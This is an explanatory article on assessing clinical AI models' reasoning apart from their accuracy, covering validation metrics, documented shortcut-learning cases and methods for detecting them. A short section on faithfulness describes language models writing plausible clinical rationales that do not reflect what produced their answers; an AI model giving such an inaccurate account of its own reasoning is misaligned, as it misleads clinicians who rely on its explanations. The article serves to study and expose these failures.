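# Assessing the reasoning of clinical AI separately from its accuracy

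## What does it mean to judge a clinical model's reasoning apart from its accuracy?

Clinical AI models take in data about a patient and return a medical judgement, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Developers build most of them with machine learning, which adjusts the model over many past cases until its outputs match the recorded answers. No one writes the resulting rule by hand, so developers can measure how often a model is right without knowing what in the X-ray or record led to its answer. Sometimes the answer comes from something unrelated to the patient's disease, such as which scanner took the image.

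Judging a model's reasoning means finding out what its answers are based on, and whether a competent clinician would accept that as medical grounds. The question applies to image classifiers, which sort films, scans or slides into categories; risk scores, which turn measurements such as age and blood results into a probability; and language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can read a case history and write a diagnosis with a rationale. Developers test all three in much the same way, because the usual test needs only the model's answer and something to compare it with.

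### How developers validate a clinical model

According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, researchers in a test accuracy study compare a test's results with a reference standard and report figures such as sensitivity and specificity. The reference standard is the best available way to determine who has the condition, such as a tissue examination or a joint reading by several radiologists. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all patients whom the test classifies correctly.

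Most models produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the AUC with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it gave a woman with cancer a higher risk than a woman without it about nine times in ten.

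These figures depend on which patients the model is tested on. Internal validation uses patients from the population that supplied the training data, often a random portion that the developers held back. External validation, the harder test, uses patients from another hospital or a later period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one favourable external result cannot prove that a model works everywhere, and that researchers should measure performance across many places and over time.

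Researchers usually test language models on exam questions, which are easy to mark. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases. Model rankings could even reverse when the cases came from health records.

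All these numbers have known limits. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% risk at which surgeons are often advised to operate more extensively. They also reject the idea that good statistical performance is enough to conclude that doctors should use a model, since that depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a needless operation. Their guidance covers 32 performance measures, and some do take these harms into account, but they could calculate all 32 for ADNEX from the women's estimated risks and actual outcomes. Two models that gave the same risks to the same women would therefore score the same on every measure, regardless of how they produced those risks.

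The reference standard used to measure accuracy also has weaknesses. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) uses the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells, but a majority vote gives each one a definite label. A high score then shows that the model agrees with a particular consensus on a particular sample. The label may also not be independent of the image being tested. According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, the main reporting guidelines require researchers to describe their reference standard but not to show that it is based on anything other than a reading of the same image. When it is based only on such a reading, a model can match it by making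 the same mistakes as the readers.

Reporting rules do little to reveal the basis for a model's output. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the current minimum for papers on diagnostic AI and draws on consultation with more than 240 people. Its checklist has 40 items, including the reference standard, the cut-offs, any analysis of errors and bias, and how an outside dataset differs from the training data, but none covers which input features produced the output.

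### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much that omission can hide. A hospital collects 1,000 chest films, 500 of which show pneumonia. A portable scanner took 90% of the pneumonia films and 10% of the others, because staff use it for patients too ill to leave their beds. A fixed scanner took the rest. Model A responds to the appearance of the lungs, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on either scanner. Model B ignores the lungs and labels every portable film as pneumonia.

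| Films | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner (450) | 405 | 450 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner (50) | 45 | 0 |
| No pneumonia, portable scanner (50) | 45 | 0 |
| No pneumonia, fixed scanner (450) | 405 | 450 |
| All films (1,000) | 900 | 900 |

Both models are 90% accurate. They also have the same sensitivity and specificity, and if each returns only a yes or no, the same AUC of 0.9. But of the 50 pneumonia patients who were X-rayed on the fixed scanner, A finds 45 and B finds none. These patients were well enough to walk to the radiology department, and the staff are more likely to have missed their pneumonia. B's output adds nothing to what the ward staff already knew when they sent for the portable machine.

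Suppose both models are then used at a hospital where every film is portable and half the patients are ill. A's accuracy stays at 90%, but B labels every patient ill, so its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. This is a distribution shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

Internal validation would not have exposed B, because a random sample of the first hospital's films has the same mix of scanners. External validation might have exposed it, but B would pass again if staff at the second hospital also kept the portable scanner for the sickest patients.

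B relies on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In their account, only some of the rules a model could learn fit the training data, and fewer also work on new data of the same kind. This smaller group includes both shortcuts and the intended rule, but only the intended rule keeps working when the data change in a systematic way.

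In one demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. A rule about shape would also have worked on the original pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with that layout could have shown which of these rules the network was using. Similar cases occur in medicine, including a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

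In a clinical setting, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but is not medical evidence for it, and that may stop predicting it elsewhere. The boundary can be hard to draw, since a doctor who hears that an X-ray was taken with a portable scanner has some reason to suspect serious illness. But the scanner is a poor basis for diagnosis because its link with pneumonia depends on the hospital's routines, which can change suddenly without any change in the disease.

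Not every unfamiliar cue is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule depends on who is judging, and that in medicine people may want a model to do better than human judgement. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) runs into the same difficulty when it compares the features that diagnostic models rely on with those that clinicians consider critical. Under a strict standard, a model can be marked as out of line with clinicians even if it uses all their critical findings, because it also uses others they had not listed. A tester who finds an unexpected cue still has to work out whether it reflects the disease.

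### Three things that people call reasoning

*Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that leads to it). According to the review, most evaluations cover only the outcome. The distinction is useful, but a language model's "flow of logic" could mean either the argument it writes or the computation behind it, so it helps to divide reasoning behaviour further.

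Cue use means which features of the input change the model's output. A and B differ in their cue use, and the concept applies to every kind of model. A tester could show both models the same lungs as they would appear on each scanner and see which model's answer changes. A risk score's candidate cues are easy to list because each is a named entry, such as blood pressure, but it is still hard to predict which will matter most. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* found that, on one breast cancer dataset, the feature that mattered most for a positive diagnosis varied by type of model.

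Expressed reasoning is the rationale that a language model writes down, treated as a clinical argument. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) defines it by what a reader can observe in a response: how it uses the information in the case, how it justifies its conclusions and what it proposes to do. Graders can score this against a rubric, a written list of criteria. An image classifier or a risk score that returns only a number has no expressed reasoning to grade. If developers attach a language model that writes a report, graders can score the report, but they learn little about the number by doing so.

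Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the answer. The question of faithfulness also arises mainly for language models, because it requires a stated rationale. Developers sometimes add a heat map to an image classifier to mark the regions that mattered, but the map may similarly fail to reflect what produced the result. Jiang and colleagues state that a good score for expressed reasoning is not evidence about the model's internal process. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something in the case or the rationale and see whether the answer changes.

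A model can have one of these properties and completely lack the other. If Model B could write, it might explain a positive result by describing a dense patch in the right lower lung. If the patch is there, the expressed reasoning is good and a radiologist would approve of it, but it isn't faithful at all, because B would have said pneumonia without any patch. If B instead wrote "portable scanner, therefore pneumonia", the explanation would be perfectly faithful, but no radiologist would accept it.

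### Right answers, wrong answers and the grounds for them

A model's answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning can be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. Together, the two pneumonia models give an example of each, where "sound" refers to how a model uses cues.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | A flags a film with clear signs of pneumonia | A clears a patient whose early pneumonia does not yet show on the film |
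| **Unsound reasoning** | B flags a pneumonia patient because the film is portable | B clears a pneumonia patient because the film is not portable |

Accuracy metrics distinguish between the columns but not the rows. A and B are equally accurate, with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones each, even though all of A's answers belong in the top row and all of B's in the bottom one.

A correct answer reached by unsound reasoning is the troublesome case, because an accuracy test counts it as a success. Jiang and colleagues hold that such an answer should score poorly for its reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) compare a model that gives such answers to a student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student does well until a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. When they tested six language models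 on 150 exam questions, only 23.3% of the clinical concepts that the models cited changed the answer when removed from the question. This measures faithfulness only loosely, because a model may keep its answer when the remaining facts are enough to support it. Still, the result suggests that a correct answer with plausible reasons can be hard to place in the table.

In ordinary medicine, a doctor can reason soundly and still reach a wrong answer. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes a hospital whose pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of tissue samples, when the true rate was between 5 and 8%. A gynaecologist who acted on those reports would often have been wrong. In Donabedian's view, such a physician may still have performed well if the assessor is judging the logic of the decisions. The same allowance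 seems fair for a model that received a false laboratory result, or that was marked wrong for disagreeing with a doubtful reference label.

When both the answer and the reasoning are bad, accuracy testing does reveal the failure, but not its cause. A developer who does not know that B depends on the scanner has little idea what to fix.

### Process and outcome in medical care

Donabedian's paper generalised this into a distinction between the outcome of care, such as recovery or survival, and its process, meaning whether the doctor gathered the right information, justified the diagnosis and chose a suitable treatment. Outcomes are concrete and few people dispute their importance, but they depend on much besides the care, can take decades to appear, and don't show where the fault lies when the overall figure is bad. Donabedian considered judgements of process less stable and less final, but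 thought they may be more relevant to whether medicine is being practised properly. He did not think they could stand alone, and generally regarded outcomes as the ultimate check on whether care works.

Donabedian also anticipated something like the problem of faithfulness. Assessors of the process of care mostly worked from patient records, and critics asked whether they were rating the care or the record, since a good doctor might keep poor notes. Some assessors also interviewed the doctors, and then had to decide whether to believe them. With a human doctor, they could at least send a colleague to watch.

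Judging a model's reasoning requires some agreement on what good reasoning is, and medical educators do not have it. While Young, Thomas and colleagues (2018, *Drawing boundaries*) were reviewing the research on clinical reasoning, pairs of reviewers agreed on which papers to include as little as 14% of the time. The team members then wrote down their own definitions of clinical reasoning and found that they differed. The finished review (Young, Thomas and colleagues, 2020, *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*) covered 625 papers. Only 37% used the phrase "clinical reasoning", and the team counted 110 other terms for it. Some of these terms named a process, such as pattern recognition, and others named a result, including "diagnostic accuracy", so part of the profession has used the accuracy of a diagnosis as a name for the reasoning itself.

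Jiang and colleagues use a narrow working definition of reasoning as combining and updating information over time to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and a defensible plan. Another team could reasonably choose a different definition, and might then give the same rationale a different score.

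## Which accurate clinical models turned out to rely on shortcuts?

The well-documented cases involve image classifiers and risk scores, so they all concern cue use. Language models can also exploit cues in the wording of exam questions, but testers use other methods to look for those. Most of the cases date from 2015 to 2024, so the models are now outdated, and several were never used outside research. In each case, researchers re-examined a model or a set of records that seemed to predict well, identified a likely shortcut, and tried to measure how much of the performance depended on it.

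### Chest X-rays

The best-known example is a pneumonia model that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital system in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals.

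The shortcut was recognising which hospital a film came from. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so knowing the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. When the team ranked every film by its hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image, the AUC was 0.861, because roughly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the same network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

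Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the team divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per film were each enough on their own to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

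These findings don't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to predict disease, so the team varied the link between the two. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients, against 0.1% at the NIH), the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the most convincing evidence in the study because the sets differed only in where the cases came from.

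The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the films showed pneumonia. Even so, the original network's score clearly fell, from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). Networks trained only at the NIH or only at Mount Sinai did no better in Indiana, scoring 0.725 and 0.756. The shortcut inflated the original network's headline score, but on these numbers it didn't make that network a worse choice for Indiana than the other two.

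The problem can also occur when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed how different the films looked only when they reviewed them by hand.

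During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams published models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) set out to test such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and DeGrave and colleagues published the journal version in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other teams had released instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the researchers built a representative version and then varied it.

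DeGrave and colleagues trained a model on 112,120 NIH X-rays and 408 images from an online COVID-19 collection, which drew on figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The model had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources.

The shortcuts included the style of the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations on the published images, the image borders, and the height of the patient's shoulders in the frame. Heat maps often highlighted these features, though some highlighted the lungs. The team then checked by editing films. In one test, they swapped the side markers between the films of an infected and an uninfected patient, and the model's estimated probability of infection for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to roughly even odds. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only a handful changed the estimate as much.

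Testing the model on films from the Valencia region of Spain removed many of these cues, though the team did not retrain the model without them. Its AUC fell to 0.76, cutting its advantage over chance by about half. The researchers had expected fewer problems with a model trained on the Valencia films, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. That model's AUC fell from 0.995 on its own data to 0.70 on the American and online films. Simpler models didn't close the gap, and neither did stricter labels that counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

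Shortcuts may explain part of even the 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. These networks still reached AUCs of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. Differences in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets. If infected men outnumber infected women in two places, a model that guesses from sex will do better than chance in both, so it will appear to succeed in external validation.

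DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That conclusion goes somewhat further than their experiments support. They showed that a network can detect sex and beam direction in either dataset, but not how much the COVID-19 models relied on those features. The warning about external validation doesn't depend on the exact share.

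In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on the NIH films. Its overall AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The suspected shortcut was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A radiologist reviewed the pneumothorax films in the test set and found drains in about 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

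Some of this gap may have arisen because untreated cases were harder to see. The gap is still a serious weakness, because the patients without a drain are the ones who need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had already warned that such a model might miss pneumothorax in the emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

### Skin images and hip X-rays

Dermatologists and surgeons often mark the skin in ink beside a suspicious mole. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a commercial network that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. They used 130 lesions, including 23 melanomas. On images without ink, the network had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 84.1%.

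The researchers compared images of the lesions with and without ink. Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, presumably because marked lesions in its training images had more often been cancerous. Sensitivity rose to 100%, but specificity fell to 45.8%, as false alarms among the 107 harmless moles increased from 17 to 58. Cropping out the ink raised specificity to 97.2% and kept sensitivity at 100%.

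The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and left their order mostly intact. The AUC alone therefore does not show most of the damage.

The hip-fracture model is the one that did no better than chance once its shortcuts were removed. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Their image model reached a moderate AUC of 0.78. The same kind of model could also predict 19 other facts from the X-ray alone, five about the patient and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case. It identified the model of scanner perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted with some success (0.79) whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority.

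Many of these facts are related to fracture. A model given only the hospital details available when the film was taken, without the image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. It performed better than the image model, and adding the image did not improve it.

To find out how much the image model relied on such facts, Badgeley and colleagues compared the same 207 fracture films from their test set with different groups of films. The patients in each new comparison group resembled the fracture patients in more ways.

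| Comparison films chosen to match fracture patients on | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus hospital details such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model was no better than chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58).

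Not every fracture detector seems to work like this. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger model, which Gale and colleagues had built with different data. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the comparison films were random or matched. The team had fewer details to match on, so it could have missed a shortcut, but the result suggests that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself. The weaker model used films shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Zech and colleagues, who shrank their chest films even further, thought that losing fine detail could lead a model to rely on confounding cues.

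### Models built on patient records

Risk scores take their inputs from the medical record, which contains a lot of information about what clinicians thought and did. In the classic case, from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the medically absurd rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers could not tell whether the network had learned the same thing, so they decided the network was too risky to use on patients.

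In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their new model added up a separate, visible contribution from each feature, and its AUC of about 0.86 was in line with the best alternatives. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well.

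Doctors could see how asthma contributed to the model's predictions, so they could delete or correct that contribution by hand. They could not use the old records to tell whether this improved the model, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often. A corrected model might even score slightly worse on those records.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how much of a record's predictive power comes from clinicians' behaviour. Using the records of 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals, they tried to predict who would be alive three years later. They compared simple models rather than testing a well-known one with high reported accuracy. For each type of laboratory test, one model used the result and the other used the timing, which included the hour, the day of the week and, for repeated tests, the gap since the last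 one. Both models also included age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of 174 tests (68%).

The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, shows how this happens. Among patients tested at 4 am with a normal result, 85.4% survived for three years, compared with 91.4% of those tested at 4 pm with an abnormally high result and 93.0% of those tested at 4 pm with an abnormally low one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is very ill, so the hour of the test reflects how ill they thought the patient was. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting, such as a hospital ward or an outpatient clinic, accounted for only part of the association between the hour and survival.

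They thought this information carries a real signal about the patient's state and can improve a prediction if researchers model it openly, so developers shouldn't always discard it. Whether it's a shortcut depends on the purpose of the prediction. A researcher estimating how many of a hospital's patients will die could reasonably use the timing of tests, but a doctor deciding whether to worry about a patient gains little from a score that reflects the worry of whoever ordered the test.

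The same issue arises with the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used products for predicting sepsis in American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment improves survival. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

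The AUC was 0.87 when the team counted every score up to discharge, including scores from after the patient developed sepsis. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so the suspected shortcut was evidence that clinicians had begun to act. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The team therefore cut off the scores at earlier and earlier points.

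| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity at the hospital's alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said her team suspected that some of the model's data perhaps unintentionally encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

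The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is larger than the effect of this shortcut, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened even if it had not relied on orders. The scoring method may also matter, because the team used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off, and an early cut-off gives sepsis patients fewer chances to receive a high score.

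Still, a score that is no better than chance before staff become suspicious can't give them much early warning. Epic replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had studied the model under different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Both could be true, because an alert that comes after one doctor's first suspicion might still prompt the rest of the team to act sooner.

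### A 2026 audit of newer image models

Developers now often build diagnostic tools on a large pre-trained model that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. If the embedding contains a shortcut, every tool built on it could pick it up. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) checked the embeddings of seven such models on 2,000 chest X-rays from one public collection, and of four models on about 1,500 from another. It looked for traces of the patient's sex, age and race beyond what the diagnosis would account for, and gave no figure for diagnostic accuracy.

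Cajas and colleagues ran 13 detection methods, three of which always reported a shortcut in artificial data that had none. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in the first collection and two or three did in the second. For age and race, three or four did in the first and two in the second. Every model showed some sign of all three attributes, but the methods disagreed considerably. Within each model, the methods also gave identical patterns for age and race, which the researchers attributed to the yes-or-no thresholds and did not treat as a finding about patients.

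The audit is up to date, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the older cases do, because an embedding can contain a patient's sex without any diagnosis depending on it. Cajas and colleagues themselves miss this difference when they cite the hip-fracture study as showing that scanner identity predicted fractures with perfect accuracy. The perfect score in that study was for recognising the scanner.

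### Types of shortcut

These cues predicted the answer for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a cue will go on working at another hospital.

| Type | Cues in these cases | Why the cue predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition artefact | Hospital, scanner, side markers, image borders | Patients with and without the disease had their images taken in different places or ways |
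| Trace of care already given | Chest drain, surgical ink, hour of a blood test, antibiotic orders | A clinician already suspected or was treating a problem |
| Patient attribute | Age, sex, recent fall | The disease is more common in some groups of patients |
| Confounding by treatment | Asthma in the pneumonia records | Extra treatment changed the outcome that the model was learning to predict |

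Shortcuts based on acquisition artefacts are the most likely to fail in a new hospital, because its radiology department will have different scanners and practices. External validation therefore has a fair chance of exposing them, although it missed some in the COVID-19 models.

Shortcuts based on traces of care hold up better across hospitals, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains and order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. A model that relies on these cues may therefore pass repeated external tests. Zech and colleagues argued that models that exploit common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. Testing such a model on patients whom nobody has yet treated for the disease or suspected of having it exposes the shortcut. Some cues, such as the use of a portable scanner, belong to two categories because they leave a mark on the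 image and also reflect a decision by staff.

A model's use of patient attributes is harder to fault. A recent fall, for example, is a good reason to suspect a broken hip. But a doctor who reads an image model's output assumes it is based on the bone. If the model has instead picked up signs of a likely fall, and the doctor has already taken the fall into account, the doctor counts the same fact twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used both, so double counting reduced performance only slightly in their data.

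When treatment confounds the data, the cue a model relies on can be medically relevant. Asthma belongs in an assessment of pneumonia, but the model got the direction of its effect wrong. The association between asthma and lower mortality would probably hold at any hospital that sends asthma patients straight to intensive care, so external validation would tend to confirm it. It would fail once doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, because asthma patients would then lose the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

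## How can testers find out which cues a diagnostic or risk model uses?

According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so accuracy alone may not expose them. To learn what a model relies on, testers have to alter its input, examine the numbers inside it, or retrain it under different conditions. Some of these methods show only that a cue is available to the model, and others show that the model uses it.

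### Masking parts of the image

A tester can hide the part of the image that a clinician would need for the diagnosis. If the model still gets the answer right, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025) with 93,203 chest X-rays and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. In the eye photographs, they masked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, because doctors examine it for signs of glaucoma.

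The researchers made five versions of each image. One was the full image. Two had the lungs or disc blacked out, either along the exact outline or with a rectangle around it. The other two kept only the outlined area or only the rectangle. The rectangle matters because an exact cut-out leaves a silhouette, which is a clue the model can use. They then trained a separate set of models on each version and tested every set on all five.

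On the chest X-rays, every model did well when tested on images masked the same way as its training images. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. For pneumonia, models trained and tested with the whole rectangle blacked out reached at least 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so what remained of the images contained more information than those three facts. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs masked found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which the mask left visible.

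These results show that the data contain shortcuts, but not that ordinary models use them, because a model trained on images without lungs has only shortcuts to learn from. The evidence about ordinary models comes from those trained on full images. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. With only the lungs visible, their AUCs for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) were close to chance or below it.

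That comparison has a weakness too, since a model might fail on a pair of lungs against a black background simply because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Some medically relevant signs also lie outside the outline, including the heart and some of the fluid in an effusion. Performance recovered when Sourget and colleagues widened the outline, but that could be because the model uses structures beside the lungs or because it uses the edges of the film.

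Masking tests on eye photographs suggested that models were detecting glaucoma from the optic disc, the relevant region. The models had an AUC of 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on the disc alone, but only 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with the rectangle around it removed. The researchers then enlarged the disc cut-outs for the glaucoma patients only. Even the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only models' AUC to 1.0, so these models were responding to size. Doctors look at the disc's proportions, because its overall size is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking could not have exposed this cue, since it lies inside the region that the tester treats as legitimate. The full-image models were never shown cut-outs, so whether they also use disc size is unknown.

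A tester can also damage the relevant area instead of hiding it. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) blurred the lungs to weaken texture, cut them into tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, and halved their brightness. They then compared how much each change lowered the model's output, and penalised models that depended much more on one property than on the others. A sound diagnosis may not need to use all three equally, so an imbalance is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

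Testers can do the equivalent of masking for a risk score by withholding entries from the record. Kamran and colleagues did something similar when they excluded every sepsis score calculated after staff had begun to act.

### Scoring patients with and without the cue

The most direct check for a suspected cue is to label each test case for it and score the groups separately. The tester should also separate patients who have the disease from those who don't. In the invented pneumonia example, splitting the pneumonia films by scanner makes Model B's shortcut obvious. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used this method for chest drains.

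Some cues, such as age, vary continuously. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) fitted curves showing how a model's true positive and false positive rates change with age. The performance of their chest X-ray models changed by about 11 to 22% per decade of life.

A gap like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. The disease may look different in one group, the labels for that group may be worse, or the training data may have included too few of its patients. In a skin model that Brown and colleagues examined, performance on acne varied with age by up to 53% per decade, but further testing did not clearly link the gap to the model's use of age. Scores for small subgroups are also noisy, which can hide a real gap. Labelling the cue can take a lot of work when an expert has to check each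 film, as with the chest drains.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular method, does a similar calculation in a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. SHAP covers patches of the image in many combinations and assigns each patch its share of the resulting change in output. Testers look through a set of maps for highlighted areas that have nothing to do with the disease.

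Attribution maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes two melanoma models with the same AUC of 0.85. The maps for one of them highlighted the dark corners of the image, which suggested a shortcut that the AUC did not reveal. But the paper also warns that a map centred on the lesion does not show that the model is using medically meaningful features there. In the eye models, for example, SHAP highlighted the optic disc but could not show whether the model was responding to its proportions or its size.

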